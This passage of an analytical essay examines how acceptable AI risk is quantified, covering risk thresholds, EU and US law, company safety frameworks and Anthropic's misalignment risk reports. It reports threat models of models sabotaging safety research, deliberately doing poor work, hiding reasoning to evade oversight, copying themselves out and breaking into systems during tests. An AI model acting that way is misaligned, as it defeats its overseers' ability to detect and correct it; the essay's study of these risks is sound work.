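One reply is that anyone who has to decide relies on a probability anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and argues that rough and contested estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. Suppose the agent's deletion tool saves the company £500,000 a year and losing the database would cost £50 million. For a company that cares only about expected cost, keeping the tool makes sense only if the yearly chance of the loss is below 1 in 100.

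This shows that the decision depends on the probability, but it doesn't show what the probability is. The managers at NASA also had a probability estimate. Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably answer that an invented probability makes a decision look better justified than it is.

The other reply is that giving numbers makes disagreement visible. Two experts who both call AI-assisted malware a "serious risk" may never discover that one means 33% and the other 60%. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates partly so that critics can point to the step they dispute. Halstead and Righetti regard rough estimates as a complement to judgement, and better than intuition alone. I find this reply persuasive for scenarios with identifiable steps, such as worms and deleted databases, but much less so for extinction, where people disagree about the steps and have little evidence on any of them.

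### A statement that meets both objections

The company could give a range for the probability of a specific event, along with the decision that depends on it. It estimated that it would lose the database once in 130 years. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly chance is between 1 in 13 and 1 in 1,300. Keeping the deletion tool requires a chance below 1 in 100, so the company can't use this estimate to decide whether to keep it.

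The company might consider storing a second backup with another firm, under a separate account, for £5,000 a year. Suppose this would save the data nine times out of ten when everything else had failed. Even at the most optimistic end of the range, it would lower the yearly chance of losing the database by about 1 in 1,400, which is worth roughly £35,000 a year. The backup is therefore worth buying whichever estimate is right, which is the kind of policy Kapoor and Narayanan prefer. It would also reduce the remaining risk to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 13,000 a year. That whole range is below 1 in 100, so people can now agree about the tool without agreeing on the probability.

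The published statement should identify which steps rest on data and which on judgement, and include each expert's answer as well as the average. The company should not claim a risk lower than the chance that its analysis is wrong multiplied by the risk if it is wrong. For example, if the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the company shouldn't claim a risk below 1 in 10,000, even if multiplying its safeguards' failure probabilities gives a lower figure.

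For larger dangers, a developer can often defend an estimate of the harm a capability would cause better than a forecast of when AI will have it. In Halstead and Righetti's study, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level of hacking skill in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both dates looked too late within months, after Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model. But the study's estimate of the extra damage if AI reaches that level without safeguards doesn't depend on the date. A developer can state such a condition in advance, test for the capability, and say which safeguards it will require before releasing a model that has it.

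## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards once its model can write powerful attack code. A risk threshold is instead defined by the probability and severity of harm, and regulators set such limits for reactors and aircraft. AI companies and lawmakers rely mostly on capability thresholds, which don't specify how much risk remains below them or who agreed to it.

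### Two kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models. Its example of a risk threshold is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold for the same danger might be a model's ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

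Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm directly. Harm depends on a model's capabilities, but also on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets are prepared. A risk threshold can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk from one than from the other. A risk threshold also lets a company choose its safeguards, so a rule written today doesn't lock in today's methods. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

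The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk, with all the difficulties of scenario models and expert judgement, and these estimates are much more uncertain than capability tests. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about attackers and weak points in infrastructure.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, an estimate above the risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. If estimates become more reliable, companies should give them more weight.

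This is a sensible compromise, but converting a risk into a capability doesn't remove the uncertainty, because somebody still has to judge which capability corresponds to the tolerated risk. Outsiders who see only the test results can't tell how uncertain that judgement was. A company that follows the recommendation should publish the conversion as well as the threshold.

### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

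Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to convert a risk tolerance, the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, into thresholds for things a developer can measure. Their example of a tolerance is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses a "key risk indicator", such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and a "key control indicator", which measures how well its safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If it can't, the developer stops development until it can.

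In their fictional illustration, a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Its developer must then protect it against theft at "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They don't show a calculation, but invented figures can supply one. Suppose experts think that if criminals stole this model, there would be a 20% chance of such damage within a year. The yearly chance of theft must then be below 5%:

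5% chance of theft × 20% chance of damage after a theft = 1%

If a later model reached 80% on Cybench and the experts raised their estimate from 20% to 50%, the chance of theft would have to be below 2%. If the best available security could only reduce it to 5%, the developer would have to stop at the earlier model. Any two of the tolerance, the capability and the safeguard therefore determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect the safeguards to be fixed in practice, because few are available for the worst dangers, which leaves capability as the main thing a developer can adjust.

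This calculation covers only theft. A paying customer could also misuse the model, so the developer needs an indicator for that too, such as how many users get around its safeguards each month. The combined risk from theft and customer misuse must stay within the same 1% tolerance, which Campos and colleagues call a "budget" that a developer can divide among dangers. If this developer reserved 0.6% for customer misuse, it would have 0.4% left for theft, and the maximum acceptable chance of theft for the first model would fall from 5% to 2%.

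The customer-service company could use the same scheme with much better data. If the agent misreads 1% of its 10,000 monthly deletion requests, the safeguards must stop 97% of the resulting deletions to stay within the limit of three. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, they must stop 99.4%. The company can measure all of these numbers, whereas the developer in the Cybench example has to rely on experts to estimate the 20%. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to quantify the link between capabilities and risks.

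### What European law requires

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Koessler and colleagues note, it requires risk management measures under which the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, makes that judgement.

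This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

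The standard that matters most here, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, would require providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it too "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers would need criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The draft's annexes cover fundamental rights and the evidence behind such criteria. Europe's standards bodies circulated it for comment in May 2026. It is not yet a European Standard, and its wording may change.

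The draft takes several definitions from the medical device standard ISO 14971, which also lets manufacturers choose their own criteria. The draft tells providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as currently accepted good practice, not the latest research. That phrase gives more guidance to the maker of a heart valve, who can look at decades of similar products, than to the maker of a new AI agent.

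Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language model underneath the agent. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can choose whether to follow the European Commission's code of practice or show compliance in some other way. Three of its measures bear directly on acceptable risk:

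| Measure | What the developer must do | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Numbers, since words such as "moderate" are enough |
| 4.1 | Define measurable tiers based on capability, justify how they keep risk acceptable, and add a safety margin | Any probability of harm in the tiers |
| 7.2 | Justify why the risk is acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Numbers in those conditions |

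At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds its current highest tier. For some risks that don't suit tiers, it may use other criteria. If it doesn't find the risk acceptable, it must not proceed, and must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions.

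The requirement that tiers be measurable does not extend to the remaining risk. A developer could define a tier as solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks, rate the risk below it "moderate", and argue that moderate risk is acceptable. It would then have given a precise test score without quantifying the risk that society bears. Still, the code goes well beyond Article 9, because the developer must write out its argument and send it to a regulator.

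The conditions required by Measure 7.2 would also be easier to check if developers put numbers in them. For example, a developer could say it will withdraw its justification if testers get past the safeguards in more than 1 in 100 attempts.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

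From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow such frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

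The New York law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the harm must result from one of several causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

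This definition specifies the severity of harm for a risk threshold, but describes its probability only as "material". One developer could therefore publish and follow a framework that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year, while another could do the same with a limit of 1 in a million.

Both laws may also discourage developers from making precise commitments, because they hold developers to their own promises. A regulator can enforce a commitment to keep a risk below 1% a year much more easily than a commitment to keep it "acceptable". A legal duty to state a number would remove this incentive to be vague.

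### What company frameworks contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Other companies joined later. By the time Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the companies' frameworks, 12 had been published.

They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria derived from the scheme by Campos and colleagues. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

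Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance:

| Company | Score for risk tolerance | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Named outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams |
| OpenAI | 16% | Severe harm defined as death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack |
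| The other nine | Below 10% | In Google DeepMind's case, "heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined |

Some of these entries are quite specific about severity, but none gives the maximum probability the company would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found no framework that documented a process for choosing a tolerance, and almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance or public input.

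The percentages deserve some caution. Campos also helped do the scoring, so the group was measuring companies against its own ideal. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment covers only what companies promise in their frameworks, and they may do more or less than that. AI Lab Watch, which used broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this assessment put Meta slightly ahead. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. But the finding that no framework gave an acceptable probability of harm depends very little on the scoring.

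Collman, Rogero and Brewer reached the same conclusion in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, based on five earlier frameworks, including a draft from xAI. They found that none of the five stated the level of residual risk its company considered acceptable or laid out a plan for quantifying its estimates. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but it presents only their own views.

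Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks list particular dangers without estimating the total risk. They want each company to estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards, and the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect one, or be unable to provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic's framework at the time left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the capability was not well enough understood. Collman and colleagues argue that a company could justify leaving out a danger by showing that its risk is below a stated percentage, but not by saying it doesn't understand the danger.

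Collman and colleagues believe, though many AI developers disagree, that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Their point about omissions doesn't depend on that belief and is essentially Kaplan and Garrick's argument for an "other" line. Collman and colleagues accept that the numbers needn't appear in the framework itself, as long as it points to a process that produces and updates them.

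### Who should choose the level

Developers currently choose the acceptable level of risk, mostly without stating it, by deciding which safeguards are good enough. They know their models best, and in most cases nobody else has set a limit. But they earn money from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to choose. Campos and colleagues also want regulators to decide, through democratic processes. Until then, they want developers to state their tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Levy and Perl's certificate also requires an authority to publish the tolerable failure rate.

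A regulator would need enough expertise to check companies' estimates. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter. They supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody at its AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office.

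Regulators who copy a risk limit for AI from another industry are still choosing how much risk to accept, because they have to decide which industry AI resembles. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

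The public could take part in the decision through consultations, as it did when American regulators set nuclear safety goals. Some regulators also look at everyday activities such as driving to infer how much risk people accept. This is weaker evidence for AI, because drivers benefit from the risk and can choose not to drive, while a person whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Such an attack could happen in any country, so a limit set in Brussels or Sacramento also affects people who had no vote there.

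The case for letting the developer choose is strongest when the people at risk can see the limit and go elsewhere. If the customer-service company publishes its limit of three wrongful deletions a month, customers who dislike it can switch to a competitor. Nobody can opt out of a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, so it makes more sense for elected governments to choose the acceptable level of those risks, regulators to check the estimates, and developers to supply the evidence.

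### Total risk or added risk

When AI makes an existing danger worse, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the added risk. Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, so a limit on all cyberattacks would make developers responsible for harm they didn't cause. A new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, has no earlier level of risk to subtract.

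They advise measuring the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

The harder problem is choosing the baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a major cyberattack, and a rule lets each new model add one percentage point to the risk that existed just before its release. After ten releases, the chance could be 20%, even though every developer followed the rule. Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this, but then the first model could use up the whole allowed increase.

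Competition creates a similar gap. Suppose either of two models alone would raise the risk by five points, and both together would raise it by six. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds only one point, given that the other exists. These claims cover only two of the six points, so nobody takes responsibility for the other four.

Some companies have written this reasoning into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its requirements if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from its own model would then be small. This argument has some merit, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use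 another. But Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A developer that relies on such a clause should at least report the total risk next to the added risk, so that readers can see the four missing points.

### Whether benefits can offset the risk

A model that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone make a poison. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a risk limit should always consider the benefits, and that larger benefits can justify a less strict limit. Guidance in other fields often excludes benefits once a risk exceeds the limit, but Koessler and colleagues think this rule applies to using a limit, not to choosing one. The distinction is useful because a company can nearly always find some benefit in the product it is about to sell, and could use that benefit to justify exceeding the limit.

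Comparing AI's risks with its benefits is difficult. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model helped make it. Revenue could also overstate the benefit if customers pay for something that harms other people.

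Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They note that Anthropic, whose founders argued that its research would improve the world's understanding of AI risk, had not published an estimate showing that it reduces risk on balance. Such an estimate would be valuable, but an approach with a small chance of enormous disaster could pass a test based only on averages if its everyday benefits were large enough. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who would suffer. A separate limit on the worst outcomes would guard against both problems, but it would mean giving up some benefits.

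### Dividing a limit among companies

Campos and colleagues' example of a tolerance is a 10% yearly chance that "an LLM" enables damage to critical infrastructure, which could apply to one company's models or to all companies' models combined. The European code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that its rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. If each company's models carried a 10% risk and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be 41% with five companies and 79% with fifteen. To keep the total at 10%, each of fifteen companies would have to stay below about 0.7%.

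Dividing the allowed risk equally among companies would be simple, but every new company would reduce the others' shares, and a small laboratory would get as much as a company with a billion users. Shares based on usage would suit harms that grow with use, such as fraud, but would suit theft less well, because thieves need to steal a dangerous model only once, however many customers it has. They would also favour the largest companies.

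Dividing a limit within one company is easier. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launch regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch company could then accept more risk from one hazard if it reduced the risk from another. Competing AI companies can't make that trade with each other, because none of them knows the others' risks.

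Somebody would therefore have to add up the estimates. The European AI Office is well placed to do this, since every developer that follows the code must send it a report on each model. But it can't add one company's "moderate" to another's "unlikely", which is probably the best practical reason for the Commission to ask for numbers, even rough ones.

### False precision and gaming

Critics of risk thresholds worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Collman and colleagues expect people to call any published estimate wrong, and regard that as "to some extent, the whole point", because people can correct an estimate only if it is published.

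A wide range also avoids false precision, but a company can't decide from the range alone whether to release a model. If the estimate runs from 0.01% to 10% a year and the limit is 1%, people who want to release the model will point to one end and people who don't will point to the other. The company should decide how to apply the limit to a range before it sees the estimate. A cautious rule would require the upper end to meet the limit, so this model would need stronger safeguards or better evidence before its release. Under the approach that Koessler and colleagues prefer, the estimate would instead trigger a review by the board or a regulator.

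Companies may also underestimate risk on purpose. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds give companies a reason to do this, and that estimates based on judgement leave plenty of room for it. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. A company could also give each assessor only one step of a scenario, so that none of them would know how their answer affected the decision. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the organism.

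Splitting up the work makes it harder for one person to aim for a particular total, but it doesn't protect against a small bias that everyone shares. If five assessors each put the probability of their step a fifth too low, the product is about two-thirds too low:

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33

Checking past estimates would help developers set their safety margins, and the European Commission's code already tells them to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Nobody can check a forecast of a rare catastrophe this way, but some of the steps leading to one happen often enough for estimates of them to be checked, such as the number of users who get past a safeguard in a month. A developer that keeps underestimating those steps should have to leave a wider margin for the rest.

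Capability thresholds don't prevent gaming either. A company can test its model half-heartedly or move the threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. That doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds. The European code requires a developer that changes its framework to record how and why, which would at least let a regulator see the company's explanation.

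## What AI developers publish about remaining risk

Outsiders have to read a company's reports on its current models to learn how much risk remains from them, because its framework describes what it will do about future models. Anthropic's reports are unusually detailed. Since October 2025, it has published four ratings of the risk that misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) will contribute to a catastrophe.

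### Four ratings in ten months

| Date | Main models | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | "Low" |

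Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first such report, as practice for duties the company might later take on under its own policy. The report mostly covers evidence that Anthropic had by August 20, 2025. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about this work, the lead author says the team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones, then combined the small claims into an argument about each of nine ways a catastrophe could begin.

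According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low but not negligible" meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. "Significant risk" is also undefined, so readers still have to guess what probability would count as significant.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four dangers. It rated both sabotage by AI models and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and help with new kinds of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just after listing these ratings, the company wrote that all four risks were "low", using the word both as a specific rating and as a loose term that included the lower ratings.

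The February report was more precise about severity. For sabotage, Anthropic was mainly concerned with actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example a relative increase of 50% or more. The footnote with this figure doesn't give a baseline likelihood. Anthropic also thought that models deliberately doing poor work on safety research were unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment, a claim that a later study could test.

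Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released. But the model was also much more capable than earlier ones, worked with less supervision and was better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic had previously relied partly on the argument that similar, earlier models had shown no dangerous goals. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these posed a significant danger with this model, but thought the same level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

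All this moved the rating only within "very low". The same wording would have covered a 10% increase in risk or a tenfold one. In the version it first published, Anthropic also said it was confident that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it left the rating unchanged but narrowed this claim to an achievable path to significant improvement on the kinds of misalignment it had already found in Mythos Preview.

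Anthropic also changed its definition of sabotage. In February, the definition included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation, but in April and August it excluded "honest mistakes". A model carelessly ruining a safety experiment would have counted as sabotage in February but not later. The increase to "low" is at least as large as it looks, because the August rating is higher even though it covers fewer kinds of failure.

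Anthropic attributed that increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had disclosed break-ins by its own models during security tests weeks earlier.

Anthropic stated all four ratings in words, without numerical ranges, whereas even the climate panel's coarse scale gives each term a range. Anthropic writes in the change log of its safety policy that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). But the commentator thezvi, who worked through most of the 186-page August report, knew of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

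The ratings also don't give a time period, so "low" could mean, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance every six months or a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years. The first would add up to about a 2% chance over ten years, roughly twenty times the second.

### How the parts add up to "low"

The August report is more explicit about how Anthropic reasons. It defines risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have prevented what they can. For the kinds of behaviour it examines, the formula is

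risk = sum over types of (chance that the type exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented)

There are three types of misalignment. Anthropic has already seen the first, known misalignment, in models that get around obstacles to finish a task, for example. The other two are unknown and severe. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones.

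Anthropic judges these factors in words. The figures below are invented to show how the formula works, with harm measured as the chance of a catastrophe if nothing prevented it:

| Type | Anthropic's judgement | Invented figures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low and likely to be prevented | 1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist; harm somewhat likely to be prevented | 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 | 1 in 20,000 |
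| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low and likely to be prevented | 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is about 1 in 14,000. More than two-thirds comes from pervasive misalignment, which Anthropic considers very unlikely and has no examples of. Thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone would measure its terms. He also rejects the judgement that safeguards would probably prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment is by definition undetected. If safeguards prevented only a tenth of that harm instead of half, the risk in that row would nearly double.

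The factors also depend on each other, which is a more serious problem. Much of the argument relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its reasoning would be more likely to have undetected misalignment, and the safeguards would prevent less of the harm.

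Suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim is false. In that case, let the chance of pervasive misalignment be 1 in 20 and the share prevented only a tenth. Leaving the other two types unchanged, the total risk becomes

0.95 × 0.00007 + 0.05 × 0.00452 ≈ 0.0003

This is about 1 in 3,400, four times the first total. One false assumption can matter more than all the separate factors, as with the shared administrator account behind the customer-service company's three safeguards.

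Anthropic concludes that its claims imply a "very low" risk, but reports "low" because of increased uncertainty. The caution is sensible, but it makes the rating harder to interpret. If the rating is meant to be an expected value, it should already account for the possibility of being wrong, as in the example above. If it is a "very low" estimate plus a safety margin, readers need to know how large the margin is.

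Another, simpler reason for the higher rating is that the formula covers only misalignment that arises by accident and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately caused misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, the overall rating had to be at least "low" whatever the formula gave. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium", but nobody has defined the terms, so it is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree about the probability.

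In the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the same report's disclosure that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with models over eleven months without bioweapon filters. A risk rating depends partly on whether the assumed safeguards are running, which is a good reason to list them beside the rating.

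### Objections to the August report

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including models sabotaging safety research, leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, copying themselves out of the company, and influencing government decisions. The February report called such a list "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each pathway would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk in general.

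Thezvi considers the list useful but disputes that inference, because preparing for eight particular dangers shows little about how a developer would handle a ninth. He notes that most of the pathways require the model to be malicious in a rather theatrical way, whereas most of the harm in recent failures at OpenAI was a side effect of models pursuing something else. He also finds it odd that the report doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of its main dangers.

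Kaplan and Garrick would have Anthropic add an "other" category for dangers it has not listed and estimate their risk. Anthropic instead argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. It could check this by counting the serious incidents since the first report that fell outside the pathways it had listed at the time.

Another objection is that much of the case relies on the developer having found no signs of trouble. A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the developer would have noticed a problem. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency. If tests would reveal it 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1 in 1,000. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 125. The detection rate is hardest to estimate for the models that matter most, because a model that is good at deception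 would be better at passing the tests.

Anthropic argues that a model would usually have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, while the company has to catch it only once. With a 10% chance of catching each attempt, 30 independent attempts would give a 96% chance of catching at least one. This argument is good if the attempts are independent, but a single blind spot could hide all of them. Thezvi doubts that the company would notice, because it overlooked its models' break-ins until it searched its old records.

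Anthropic has also reworded the thresholds against which it compares its models. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to plausibly double the pace of progress. If models normally improved as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing would allow, a year at double the pace would match an 81-fold increase. The February wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. Anthropic clarified this in April and said the substance had not significantly changed.

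In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It now covers models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists on a well-funded team. Thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook models that help in other ways.

He thinks a company should sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, and to meet a much higher bar before changing one. He expects Anthropic to change or ignore a threshold that a harmless model crosses, and to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically crosses none. If he is right, the company's judgement matters more than its written limits, and outsiders can't check that judgement in advance. The public change log at least lets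 readers see when the wording changed.

### An outside review of the evidence

Anthropic's policy allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust had not requested one for the August report, but part of the February report did receive an outside review. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation organisation METR, examined the claim that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from research automation by Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model.

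Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research in general because it could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. The main evidence was therefore a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

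The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have appeared to show unanimous support for Anthropic's conclusion.

Even if the model could replace a researcher, the overall risk could still have been very low if that ability was extremely unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. But Anthropic could hardly rely on that. It wrote in August that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood of harm from automated research, and that very large effects were at least plausible once AI could do nearly all the work. The case for "very low" therefore depended heavily on showing that the model was not yet capable enough, which the survey didn't do.

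METR found other weaknesses in how Anthropic ran the survey. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and the company contacted them to clarify. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. The accurate result was 15 answers of "less than 50%" and one missing answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. If a company questions only the people whose answers suggest danger, its corrections will tend to lower the apparent risk.

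The wording may also have influenced people. Employees read in the introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its earlier trials, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

METR also objected to the argument behind the survey. It said AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the overall direction. It added that Anthropic needed to explain why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, since Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for all of them.

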